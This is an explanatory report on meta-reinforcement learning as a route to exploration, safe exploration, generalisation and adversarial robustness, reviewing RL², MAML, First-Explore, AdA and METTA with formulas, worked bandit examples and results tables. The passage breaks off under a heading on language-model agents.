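# Meta-learning as a route to exploration, safe exploration, generalisation and adversarial robustness: what has been shown

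## The claim, and how a learning algorithm can be learned

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a machine-learning system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Ordinary machine learning produces a program with a particular skill, such as playing Go or telling photographs of cats from those of dogs, while meta-learning produces one that can learn a new game or a new set of photographs from a small amount of experience. The idea dates from the late 1980s. Much of the recent work is in reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a game player or a robot controller) learns from the rewards that its actions bring. Meta-learning in which the agent learns each task this way is called meta-reinforcement learning.

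The usual reason for meta-learning is to learn faster, but some researchers think learned algorithms will also cope with problems that hand-designed algorithms handle badly. This report covers four of these problems: exploring well, exploring without doing harm, generalising to unfamiliar tasks, and resisting inputs that someone has tampered with.

### The four problems

Exploration means trying something whose payoff is unknown instead of something that already works, as when a newcomer to a town skips a decent café to try another. The simplest hand-designed method mixes random actions into the agent's current best behaviour. In a recorded seminar talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune (2023) used two Atari games to show where this method fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns nothing until they have jumped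 over a skull and fetched a key, so random play almost never scores. In Pitfall, nearly everything a beginner does loses points, and the algorithms of the time learned to stand still.

The obvious repair is to give the agent a bonus for reaching new places. One such method scored about 11,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, where standard algorithms had managed between 0 and 2,500, though people still scored far more. Clune attributed this gap to two faults. An agent that has used up the novelty nearby can wander off and forget a promising frontier that it once knew how to reach. The random actions that keep it exploring also tend to knock it off a difficult path before it can get back to the end. Clune's group then fixed both faults by hand in Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the places it has reached, goes back to one of them without any random actions, and only then explores.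 It scored about four times the previous best on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human expert.

Hand-designed exploration can work, so the complaint against it is more that each advance depends on a person working out what is going wrong. Go-Explore also needed its designers to decide what counts as a new place.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, defines safe exploration as learning while never, or only very rarely, taking catastrophic actions, meaning those that harm people, equipment or anything else of value. For example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot may have set exactly the right penalty for breaking a vase, but the robot still has to break one before it can learn from the penalty. Experimenters mostly deal with this by building guard-rails, which Lehman notes they build afresh for each robot or kind of task.

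Generalisation here means competence on tasks that differ from the training tasks. A driver who learned on dry roads needs it when first driving on ice. Generalisation is hard to design for because designers can't list every situation in advance, and an agent may do something wildly inappropriate in one they left out.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For example, a few well-placed stickers on a stop sign can make a vision model misread it, though they wouldn't fool a driver. The main hand-designed defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on such inputs so that it learns to resist them. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (2020) describes several possible drawbacks of such defences. Robust models may need more data or computation,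 or may lose some accuracy, and fixing one weakness can make another worse.

### Who expects what

The claim combines what several people have written, mostly about one or two of the four problems each, and they are not equally confident. No single author appears to have made it about all four.

The most ambitious part of the claim comes from Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, short for AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to produce general AI. Clune argues mainly from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program whole systems by hand. Later they designed only the visual features by hand and let machine learning combine them, and from about 2012 they learned entire systems from data, which worked better. Clune expects learned components to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself, and also expects that learning the learning algorithm could improve how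 well networks generalise. A table in the paper lists parts that general AI might need and marks those that learned learning algorithms could supply, including "intelligent exploration". It has no entry for safe exploration or adversarial robustness.

Clune described the programme as "an all-in bet on meta-learning" in the abstract of a workshop talk, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take a similar view, calling learned learning algorithms the "next natural step" now that learned components have replaced so many hand-crafted ones.

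The trend is suggestive evidence, but the learned version wins only once there is enough data and computation, and that condition is hard for meta-learning to meet. A vision system learns from photographs, whereas the outer training of a learner needs whole runs of learning, so a single data point may be an agent's entire attempt to master a game. Clune acknowledged in the 2019 paper that the computation required limited how complex the tasks could be, how long they could last and how many steps of outer training were feasible. The trend is also little guide to which problems a learned algorithm will solve. Vision systems became more accurate when researchers stopped designing the features, but they were still easy to fool with adversarial images.

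Clune's other argument is that the approach has worked once already, since evolution, a slow and unintelligent process, produced brains that learn quickly. Lehman applies the comparison to safety, calling the instincts of curiosity and fear "nature's hard-won solution to the problem of safe exploration" for an individual animal. A young goat is drawn to new things but shies away from a drop without having to fall first. But evolved drives can misfire when the surroundings change. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of hunger in rich countries, where obesity or drug addiction kills more people than starvation does.

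Lehman doubts that meta-learning, or anything else, can make exploration safe without human oversight, because knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from somewhere. It could come from an accurate model of the world with the catastrophes marked in it, from labelled examples of everything unsafe, or from practice under an overseer who steps in. Lehman also warns that a robot that has learned how to explore may damage itself in a new environment by exploring in the way it learned. Lehman does discuss meta-learning as a remedy for unfamiliar situations, where an agent that has learned how to learn might adjust quickly from its own mistakes. This is a reasonable hope for generalisation, but it is less suited to safety because the agent still has to make the mistakes.

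Other papers have tried to use meta-learning for safety and adversarial robustness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) argues that earlier meta-learning methods sped up adaptation but ignored safety during it, and proposes meta-learned instincts as a remedy. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* describes a learned optimiser, a trained replacement for the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. The optimiser is first trained on models undergoing adversarial training. It then trains new models without adversarial examples, in the hope that some of the robustness carries over.

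In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) ask whether a learned update rule can help with exploration. An update rule is the formula or network that determines how an agent's weights change after experience. Theirs can add randomness to these changes as a way of exploring. They based its inputs and structure on earlier hand-designed methods, so the learned rule is still partly designed by hand.

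### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-learning involves two learning processes that run at different speeds. The outer loop is the slow training that shapes the learner across many tasks. The inner loop is the faster learning that the trained learner does within one task.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout. In the inner loop, the robot spends its first hours in a new kitchen opening cupboards and remembering what is in them. The outer loop runs beforehand, over many training kitchens, and adjusts how the robot learns a new kitchen so that it cooks better there.

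The survey puts the goal of the outer loop into one formula. Let $f_\theta$ be the inner loop, with $\theta$ standing for all the numbers that the outer loop may adjust. Let $p(M)$ be the distribution that supplies the training tasks, and $M$ one task from it. The learner gets a fixed number $H$ of episodes in that task, an episode being one attempt from start to finish, and $D$ is the record of everything that happens in them. The outer loop then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

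$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{\tau\in D_{K:H}}G(\tau)\;\middle|\;f_\theta,\,M\right]\right]$$

$G(\tau)$ is the return of one episode $\tau$, meaning its total reward, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. The sum adds the returns from episode $K$ onwards. The inner average is over repeated runs of the learner on the same task, since some runs go better than others by chance, and the outer average is over tasks. $J$ is therefore the learner's performance while it adapts and afterwards, averaged over the training tasks.

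This formula has no term for exploration, but a learner that maximises $J$ will still explore if doing so gains more reward than it loses. The learner doesn't know at the start which task it is in. Finding out means giving up some reward now, but the information can lead to more reward in the remaining episodes. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to design a curiosity bonus, because the right amount of curiosity depends on the tasks and the outer loop can in principle find it.

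With $K=0$, every episode counts, so early mistakes lower the learner's score. With a larger $K$, the first $K$ episodes don't count, and Beck and colleagues note that this encourages risk-taking. That may be desirable in a simulator, but a robot practising in someone's kitchen could break things.

Harm affects $J$ only if it lowers the reward. If breaking crockery doesn't reduce the robot's reward, nothing in the outer loop favours a careful robot, however many kitchens the robot trains in. The average also covers only tasks drawn from $p(M)$. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the survey, describes the approach as a trade-off. The learner needs less data on each new task, but training takes significantly more data than standard learning, and the learner may become less general because the outer loop has fitted it to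 particular tasks.

### Learned starting weights, or a memory that learns

Most of the systems that Clune discusses fall into two families, which differ in what the outer loop is free to change.

The best-known member of one family is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. Here the inner loop is gradient descent, the standard procedure that nudges a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its error. People wrote that procedure, and the outer loop leaves it alone. What it learns is the set of weights from which the procedure starts. If $L_i$ is the error on task $i$ and $\alpha$ the size of a step, one inner step and the outer goal look like this:

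$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\;\sum_i L_i(\phi_i)$$

The starting weights $\theta$ are the same for every task, and $\phi_i$ are the weights after adapting to task $i$. The outer loop measures the error after adaptation, normally on fresh examples from the same task, and computes how changing $\theta$ would have changed that error. It searches for starting weights that are a short distance from good weights for each task, even if they perform well on none of the tasks before adaptation.

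The promise of meta-learning depends on the inner step improving the model. Deleu and Bengio (2018) point out in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that the usual framework enforces this only mildly, if at all. The outer loop minimises the average loss across tasks, which can be low even if adapting makes the model worse on some of them.

In the other family, the learner is a network with a memory. This is classically a recurrent network, which carries internal activity forward from one moment to the next. The network receives its latest observation, its last action and the reward that followed. Its weights stay fixed for the whole task and only its activity changes, yet its behaviour improves because the outer loop has set the weights so that the activity stores and uses what has happened so far. This is a form of in-context learning, which means adapting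 to a task from the examples or history in the input without changing the weights. Clune reports that such networks learned to explore, to exploit what they had found, and to balance the two on simple reinforcement-learning tasks.

In theory, as Clune also notes, either design can represent any learning algorithm, but we can't infer from this which algorithm the outer loop will find. In practice, the designs seem to differ in how they handle strange tasks. A MAML learner falls back on gradient descent, which will usually make some progress on such a task given enough data and steps. A memory network has no such fallback. Its inner algorithm is whatever worked on the training tasks, not something a person wrote, and it may do anything on a history unlike any in training. But the memory network is also the design that could come up with a way of learning no person has thought of, which is the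 possibility that excites Clune.

### A worked example with two arms

A gambling problem shows how exploration can arise from the formula and how it can go wrong. A machine has two arms, one of which is known to pay 0.5 on every pull. The other is unknown. It has a 0.3 probability of being a good arm, which pays 1 on every pull, and is otherwise a dud, which always pays 0. Each task is a new machine, and the player gets ten pulls, all of which count towards the score.

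A player who ignores the unknown arm earns 10 × 0.5 = 5. Now take a player who tries the unknown arm once and then stays with whichever arm is better. With probability 0.3 the arm is good and the player earns 10. With probability 0.7 it is a dud, and the player gets 0 from the first pull and 4.5 from the other nine. The average is

$$0.3\times 10+0.7\times 4.5=6.15.$$

An outer loop that trains on many such machines will therefore push the learner towards trying the unknown arm once. That first pull earns only 0.3 on average, less than the safe 0.5, so a learner that considered only the next pull's reward would never make it. The pull is worth making because its result can guide the nine that follow. With only two pulls per machine, trying the unknown arm first would earn 0.95 on average, against 1 for ignoring it, so the outer loop would train the learner to leave it alone.

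Suppose someone then puts the ten-pull learner to work where good arms are rarer and the probability is 0.05. Its habit now earns

$$0.05\times 10+0.95\times 4.5=4.775,$$

which is less than the 5 it could have had by never exploring. The break-even probability is 1/11, or about 0.09. The learner can't discover this for itself during use. One pull tells it everything about the arm in front of it and almost nothing about how common good arms are, and its memory starts afresh with the next machine. The belief that exploring is worthwhile sits in the weights, where only the outer loop can revise it. Nor did the learner meet any machine that it had not seen in training. Good arms and duds were both there, and only the proportions have changed.

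If only the last nine pulls counted, trying the unknown arm would earn an average of 4.725 at a probability of 0.05, against 4.5 for ignoring it, so the habit would survive. If a dud also broke something when pulled, a learner with the habit would break something on seven machines out of ten and still score 6.15, because the reward doesn't include breakage. Subtracting 2 points for each breakage during training would lower the habit's average to 4.75, below the 5 points for ignoring the arm, so the outer loop would favour a learner that leaves it alone. That caution would come entirely from the penalty, which somebody had to think of and put a number on.

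### How far away the test is, and what to compare with

The meaning of "it generalises" depends on the test tasks. A within-range test uses new tasks from the same range as the training tasks, such as fresh machines with the probability still at 0.3. An out-of-range test keeps the family of tasks but moves a setting beyond what training covered, such as changing the probability to 0.05 or setting the known arm's reward to 0.9. In the second example, the habit of trying the other arm once earns 8.67, while ignoring that arm earns 9. A new-family test uses tasks of a different kind from every training task, such as a maze for a learner that has only pulled arms.

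Success on a within-range test is a real achievement, since the learner has never met those particular tasks, but the outer loop trained it for tasks of that kind. The claim about unfamiliar tasks has to be tested at the other two grades. Beck and colleagues observe that test tasks may not match the training tasks, and that the problem is worse when the test tasks fall outside the range of the training distribution. Peng (2021), in *A Brief Survey of Associations Between Meta-Learning and General AI*, says that meta-learning usually copes only with similar tasks, but is hopeful that it will handle vastly different ones in the future. The choice of outer loop can also affect performance on unfamiliar tasks, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares outer-loop methods with this in mind.

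The choice of baseline matters as much as the distance. Beck and colleagues compare the meta-trained robot cook with one that trains in a *single* kitchen and then fine-tunes (continues ordinary training) in the new one. If the meta-trained robot did better, we couldn't tell whether that was because it had learned to learn or because it had seen more kitchens. A fairer baseline would have ordinary training in all the same kitchens, with the same amount of data, followed by the same fine-tuning.

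A player without memory, given ordinary training on the same machines, settles on the known arm and earns 5, so the meta-learned player's extra 1.15 comes from adapting within the task. But a hand-written program that tries the unknown arm once and then keeps the better one would also earn 6.15, without any meta-learning.

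## Memory-based agents that learn to explore

The hand-written program that earned 6.15 on the two-armed machine worked because somebody had already figured out that the unknown arm was worth one pull. In 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) independently showed that an outer loop can find strategies like this from reward alone. Both used much the same kind of agent, a recurrent network that keeps its memory throughout a task.

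### Training without clearing the memory

The name RL² refers to one reinforcement-learning algorithm learning another. The procedure, with a maze as the task, goes like this:

1. Draw a new maze from the training distribution and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network play one episode. At each step it receives what it can see, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal that marks the end of an episode.
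3. Put the agent back at the start of the same maze, but leave its memory alone, and let it play again.
4. After the last episode, add up the rewards from all of them. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that this total tends to rise.
5. Go back to the first step with a different maze.

Exploration is worthwhile because the agent keeps its memory between episodes in the same maze. If the memory were cleared after every episode, finding the target would help the agent only once. Clearing it between mazes prevents the agent from relying on its memory of one maze, so it has to learn how to find its way around a new one.

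The network needs the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed only this input, their agent did no better than chance on any of their bandit tasks (choosing among the arms of a gambling machine).

### Results against hand-designed methods

Bandits were the natural first test because mathematicians had studied them for decades. Thompson sampling, from 1933, randomly guesses each arm's payout in line with the evidence so far, then pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, and the bonus is larger for arms with few pulls. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of what a pull would reveal. Pulling the arm with the highest score is provably the best strategy if play never ends and later rewards count for slightly less.

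In Duan and colleagues' bandits, each arm paid 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing, and the probabilities were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The comparison was a fair one. Thompson sampling and the Gittins method had the true distribution to work from, and the researchers tuned the adjustable methods separately for each setting. These are average total rewards over 1,000 new machines in three of the nine settings:

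| Setting | RL² | Gittins index | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | Random pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 249.6 |

The learned agent could slightly outperform the Gittins index on short runs because the index isn't designed for them. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explains that a meta-learner can account for a run being short and stop exploring sooner. But the ten-pull setting is a weak test of exploration, because a greedy method that always pulled the arm with the best record so far scored 6.5 there, the same as the Gittins index.

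On the longest runs with the most arms, where exploration matters more, the learned agent did clearly worse than the Gittins method. To find out whether the network or its training caused the gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices. It then matched the Gittins method on new machines, so this kind of network could represent a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

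Wang and colleagues got a similar result on two-armed machines with 100 pulls. Their agent lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins method. The figures average the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they reflect the approach's performance under favourable settings. Both groups' bandit comparisons used new machines from the training distribution.

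Duan and colleagues also built mazes that the agent saw in first person. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each step, and it had two episodes per maze. It trained on 1,000 small mazes and was then tested on 1,000 new ones of the same size, so within the range it had trained on. Its successful routes in the new mazes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It had evidently remembered something about where the target was, though it sometimes forgot and searched again.

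They then tested the agent in nine-by-nine mazes, after training it on five-by-five ones. With four times as many steps allowed, it reached the target about 97% of the time, and its routes shortened from 180 steps on the first attempt to 152 on the second. The second route was no longer than the first in 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. These numbers come from the best training run, and runs varied a lot. No one ran a hand-written search program in the same mazes, so the results show that the agent learned to explore, but not that it explores better than a hand-written program would.

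### Why the learned strategy fits its training tasks so closely

The bandit scores are close to the best any method could achieve, as theory would lead us to expect. A Bayes-optimal strategy starts with the correct odds for the tasks it might face, updates them correctly after every observation, and chooses its actions to earn the most on average over the whole run. On the two-armed machine with a 0.3 chance of a good arm, that means trying the unknown arm once and then keeping the better one. The outer loop maximises average reward over the training tasks, and the Bayes-optimal strategy by definition has the highest average, so an outer loop that fully succeeded would find a strategy that earns just as much.

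*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether meta-training produces Bayes-optimal behaviour in practice, using 14 simple tasks for which the optimal strategy could be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the odds of a biased coin from its tosses, and four were two-armed bandits. Every task lasted 20 steps.

The researchers first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they gave the trained network and the optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their predictions were. In the bandit tasks, they compared rewards instead, because several different strategies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on all these tests, which stayed within the training range, and separate training runs that started differently learned the same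 behaviour.

The researchers also compared the internal states of the trained network and the optimal agent. An optimal player of a bandit that pays 1 or nothing needs to remember only how many wins and losses each arm has had. They trained a small translator network to convert one agent's internal state into the other's, then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well. Translating the other way worked less well, probably because the trained network kept details it didn't need. For example, it might store heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads, although both give the same evidence about the coin.

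The similarity in internal states is weaker evidence than the match in behaviour, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks often had internal states resembling the optimal agent's. The researchers suspect that almost any history produces a distinct internal state in a large network, whether or not the network can use that information.

The greatest strength of learned exploration is that it can become Bayes-optimal, meaning that no hand-designed method can do better on average on tasks drawn from the training distribution. Its main limitation is that the strategy is optimal only for that distribution, which is why the ten-pull learner in the two-arm example did badly when good arms became rarer.

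Wang and colleagues had already seen this effect in their bandits. They trained some agents on machines with two linked arms, whose chances of a payout always added up to one. These agents could learn about both arms by pulling either, and they beat agents trained on independent arms whenever the test machines were linked. When tested on independent arms, they did worse than the agents trained on such arms, because they kept relying on the link. Agents did better on other out-of-range tests, such as one that changed the odds but kept the link. Those trained on linked arms that paid out 25% and 75% of the time did about as well on arms at 40% and 60% as agents trained on those harder machines.

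### Why the outer loop can miss exploration

Mikulik and colleagues say their result holds only if the network can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it. They expect one or both conditions may fail on more complex tasks. When the network has to learn to explore, training can fail to reach the optimal strategy even on a very simple machine.

Early in training, a network doesn't yet know how to use what it finds out. Suppose that it tries the unknown arm of the two-armed machine once, ignores the result and goes back to the known arm for the other nine pulls. On average it earns

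$$0.3+9\times 0.5=4.8,$$

against 5 for never trying the unknown arm. The outer loop therefore discourages the pull, even though trying the arm and then using the result would earn 6.15.

How good does the learner have to be at using the result before exploring pays? Say that it goes back to the known arm after every dud, but sticks with a good arm only a fraction $q$ of the time. Its average is then

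$$4.8+1.35\,q,$$

which passes 5 when $q$ is about 0.15. Below that level exploring is a mistake, and a learner that has stopped exploring gets no practice at using discoveries, so it may never reach the level at which exploring would pay.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, identified this trap and gave two conditions for it. Exploring must reduce immediate reward, and it must be worthwhile only if reliable exploitation follows. They argue that longer training doesn't help when both hold, because the learner has settled on a strategy that every small change seems to make worse.

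Agents can learn to avoid the trap. One of Wang and colleagues' machines had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. Nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount revealing which arm paid 5. Pulling the informative arm first earned an average of 0.55 on that pull, compared with 1.4 for picking one of the others at random. The agent learned to pull it first anyway, then used the remaining four pulls on the arm that paid 5. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, whereas trying the other arms one by one until the one that pays 5 turns up earns 11.

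By the same kind of calculation, a learner on this machine has to act on the information only about 6% of the time to do better than random pulls of the ordinary arms. This threshold is lower than on the two-armed machine, which may be part of why the outer loop succeeded. Wang and colleagues also gave the agent a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which they reduced to zero during training. The bonus would have kept the agent trying the informative arm for a while even when that didn't increase its total reward.

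### First-Explore: separate training for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, splits exploring and exploiting between two strategies. The explorer and the exploiter share most of a network but have separate output layers. The explorer plays an episode, and the exploiter then plays one with the record of everything the explorer has done so far. Training reinforces the exploiter's actions when its score equals or beats its best so far on that task. It reinforces the explorer's actions when the exploiter's next score sets a new best. The explorer's own score doesn't count, so training can reinforce low-scoring actions that help the exploiter.

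Neither the explorer nor the exploiter would collect much reward over a whole task alone. After training, the researchers therefore test different numbers of exploring episodes on new tasks, choose the number that gives the highest total reward, and let the exploiter play the remaining episodes.

They tested the system on three kinds of task:

- **A ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls.** One arm always pays 0.5. The others have averages that vary from machine to machine around zero, so a random one is a bad bet although the best of them is usually well above 0.5.
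- **Dark treasure rooms.** The agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and sees only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects are worth anything from −4 to 2. It has ten episodes of nine steps each, and the objects come back every time.
- **Ray mazes.** The agent gets 15 distance readings and can see three goal locations, but it can't tell which are treasures worth 1 and which are traps worth −1. Each has a 30% chance of being a treasure, and there are four episodes.

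The researchers also made easier versions of the first two, in which exploring lost no reward on average. In one, the fixed arm gave a reward of 0, and in the other, the objects were worth between 0 and 2.

The comparison agents were RL² and two later systems that also train a single strategy on total reward. VariBAD has a separate component that estimates which task it is in. HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new places and reduces it to zero over the course of training. The figures are average total rewards:

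| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | For reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported | 123.3 (Thompson sampling) |
| Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported | 122.7 (Thompson sampling) |
| Treasure rooms, −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | at most 1.78 (one perfect exploring episode, then exploiting) |
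| Treasure rooms, 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | none |
| Ray mazes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | at most 0.64 (perfect play) |

The two versions of the bandit are the best evidence for the trap. Raising the fixed arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 can't reduce the available reward, yet RL²'s total fell by more than half. In four of its five training runs, it learned to pull the fixed arm every time, which earned exactly 50 points. VariBAD and HyperX did badly even on the easier bandit, so Norman and Clune left them out of the comparison.

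In the harder treasure rooms, a new object gives an average reward of −1, and only a third of the objects are worth returning to. A first visit is worthwhile only if the agent can return more than three times, and it has at most nine later episodes in which to do so. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still in these rooms and to spin on the spot in the ray mazes.

HyperX's failure in the treasure rooms shows that curiosity bonuses can fail to teach an agent to explore. While the bonus lasted, the agent moved around but mostly revisited places it had already been, and as the bonus faded it learned to stay put. Training it for ten times as long only prolonged the same decline.

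All of these tests used new tasks from the training distribution, which also supplied the tasks used to choose the number of exploring episodes. The gains are large, but none of the tests measured how the explorer behaves in an unfamiliar kind of maze. The meta-learned agents in the comparison were also all trained on total reward across episodes. Other meta-learning methods reward only the final episode, so exploring in earlier episodes carries no immediate penalty. Norman and Clune left a comparison with those methods to future work.

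First-Explore is mixed evidence for the larger claim about learned algorithms. It learned how to explore, and it beat two good hand-designed algorithms on bandit problems. But a standard outer loop had failed, and two people had to work out why and then design the split between exploring and exploiting. Much the same happened with Go-Explore, though in ordinary reinforcement learning rather than meta-learning.

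The explorer is also less safe, because its own rewards don't count and a penalty for dangerous actions therefore has little effect on it. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people in the kitchen by trying a new recipe, even though it is penalised for doing so. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explorer's training, but didn't test one.

### AdA: the same recipe on billions of tasks

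Experiments on bandits and small mazes leave open whether learned exploration can work in a rich world. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind tested this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). They scaled up RL², using a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) as the memory.

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere that comes near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent may see all, some or none of the rules. Some rules are dead ends that use up an object the agent needs. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. The designers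 estimate that XLand 2.0 can generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion.

In one test task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world didn't contain one at the start. One hidden rule would create the cube, and another would destroy the objects needed to make it. AdA tried pairs of objects until it found the right one or could no longer make the cube. In later episodes it went directly to the right pair and got faster at bringing them together.

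The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with worlds and games that were not in the training set, so it was a within-range test, although the range was enormous. AdA's final-episode score improved on more than 80% of the tasks when it had more episodes to practise in. It had trained with at most six episodes per task but was still improving with 13, so it generalised modestly beyond the length of practice it had trained on. It stopped improving beyond 13 episodes until the researchers trained it with up to 24 episodes and a longer memory.

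The researchers also trained an agent that got only one episode per task, which helps to separate learning within a task from general skill. AdA matched this agent on a first attempt, so its advantage was the ability to use later attempts.

The comparison with people used 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. These had the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, but they were chosen to be interesting, and some depended on situations that the generator rarely produced, so they fall somewhere between a within-range and an out-of-range test. A hundred people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how the world worked. Each person then got one, two, three, five or eight attempts at a given task. No one repeated a task with a different number of attempts, because they would have remembered it.

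AdA's median score rose with the number of attempts at least as steeply as the human players' did. The rate of improvement is a better comparison than the scores themselves, because the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People could use one object as a tool to move another, which AdA couldn't do, probably because such situations were extremely rare in training. AdA solved some tasks that people didn't, likely because those tasks needed very precise control.

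"Human-timescale" describes only what happens after training. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, which would be more than a century of play even if each step were a single frame at 30 frames a second. The human players had a lifetime of experience with the real world, but their only experience of the agent's world was those 23 tasks.

Success depended on the agent's memory and the choice of training tasks as well as on scale. A plain recurrent network, the kind of memory used in 2016, failed to adapt in these worlds. Adding attention, which lets a network look up particular moments from its past, recovered most of the transformer's performance. Choosing training tasks at random worked much worse than an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of what the agent could do.

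AdA also may not have faced the problem that RL² failed to solve. Norman and Clune point out that AdA always tried to maximise its score in the current episode, so its tasks may not have required it to give up reward for information. XLand gives reward only when the goal is satisfied and has no traps worth −4. A failed experiment can ruin an episode, but an agent that didn't know the solution would probably have scored nothing anyway.

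### METTA: sparse rewards and new families of task

A more recent system, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, October 2026), works on a much smaller budget and was tested on tasks that differ more from its training tasks. It divides the agent's memory into two parts. Within an episode, the memory is a small network, and gradient descent updates its weights at every step to store what is happening. When the episode ends, the agent saves a summary of it and starts the next one with a fresh memory, but it can look up earlier summaries.

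METTA brings some gradient descent back into a memory-based agent. The gradient steps train the memory to store and recall its inputs, not to increase reward directly. Outer-loop training determines what the memory stores and how the agent acts on it, and the weights learned there stay fixed after training.

The exploration test was a seven-by-seven maze with a reward only at the goal, which was at least ten steps from the start. The agent had ten episodes of up to 500 steps each. It trained on 100 combinations of start and goal, and the researchers tested it on 24 others, a within-range test. They compared it with two transformer-based agents, TrMRL and ECET, after 1.5 million steps of training:

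| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between successive episodes | Steps until success or time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |

An overlap of 1 means that the agent went to exactly the same places in one episode as in the one before. This makes sense only once it has found the goal, so the overlap has to be read together with the number of steps. TrMRL had complete overlap and was slow, which suggests that it was often repeating a poor route. METTA clearly explored better, but it still spent most of each episode in places it had visited in the previous one. The comparison doesn't include a simple program that keeps a list of the places it has visited, which might do well in such a small maze. The agents were also trained very little compared with AdA, so the transformers might catch up with more training.

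METTA's success in the maze fell sharply when the step-by-step changes to its memory were switched off and the episode summaries were kept. The agent seems to need a detailed record of its current search when there is no reward to guide it.

The most demanding tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two of its benchmarks, ML10 and ML45, are new-family tests, in which an agent trains on some families of task and is tested on others. The arm and its controls stay the same. METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time on the unfamiliar families and led the other meta-learning methods by up to about 40 percentage points. All the methods had the same amount of experience, and the other methods used their makers' default settings.

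The agent could see the coordinates of the goal in these tests, so it had to work out what kind of task it was facing but didn't have to search for the goal. The results therefore don't prove that learned exploration carries over to new kinds of task. Switching off the memory changes that had been so important in the maze made little difference on ML10.

The changes did matter in a third Meta-World test, in which the arm had to push an object to a hidden goal that it could find only by trying. The full agent succeeded far more often in its first episode than the version without the changes, which was still behind after 25 episodes. But this test was within the training range, with new goal positions for a pushing task the agent had already practised.

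## Language-model agents trained to explore over repeated attempts

RL² has to train a network from scratch to use its memory. A language model can already learn in context, with the text it can read at once (its context window) serving as memory. However, early language models were poor at the separate skill of choosing what information to collect.

### Exploration without special training

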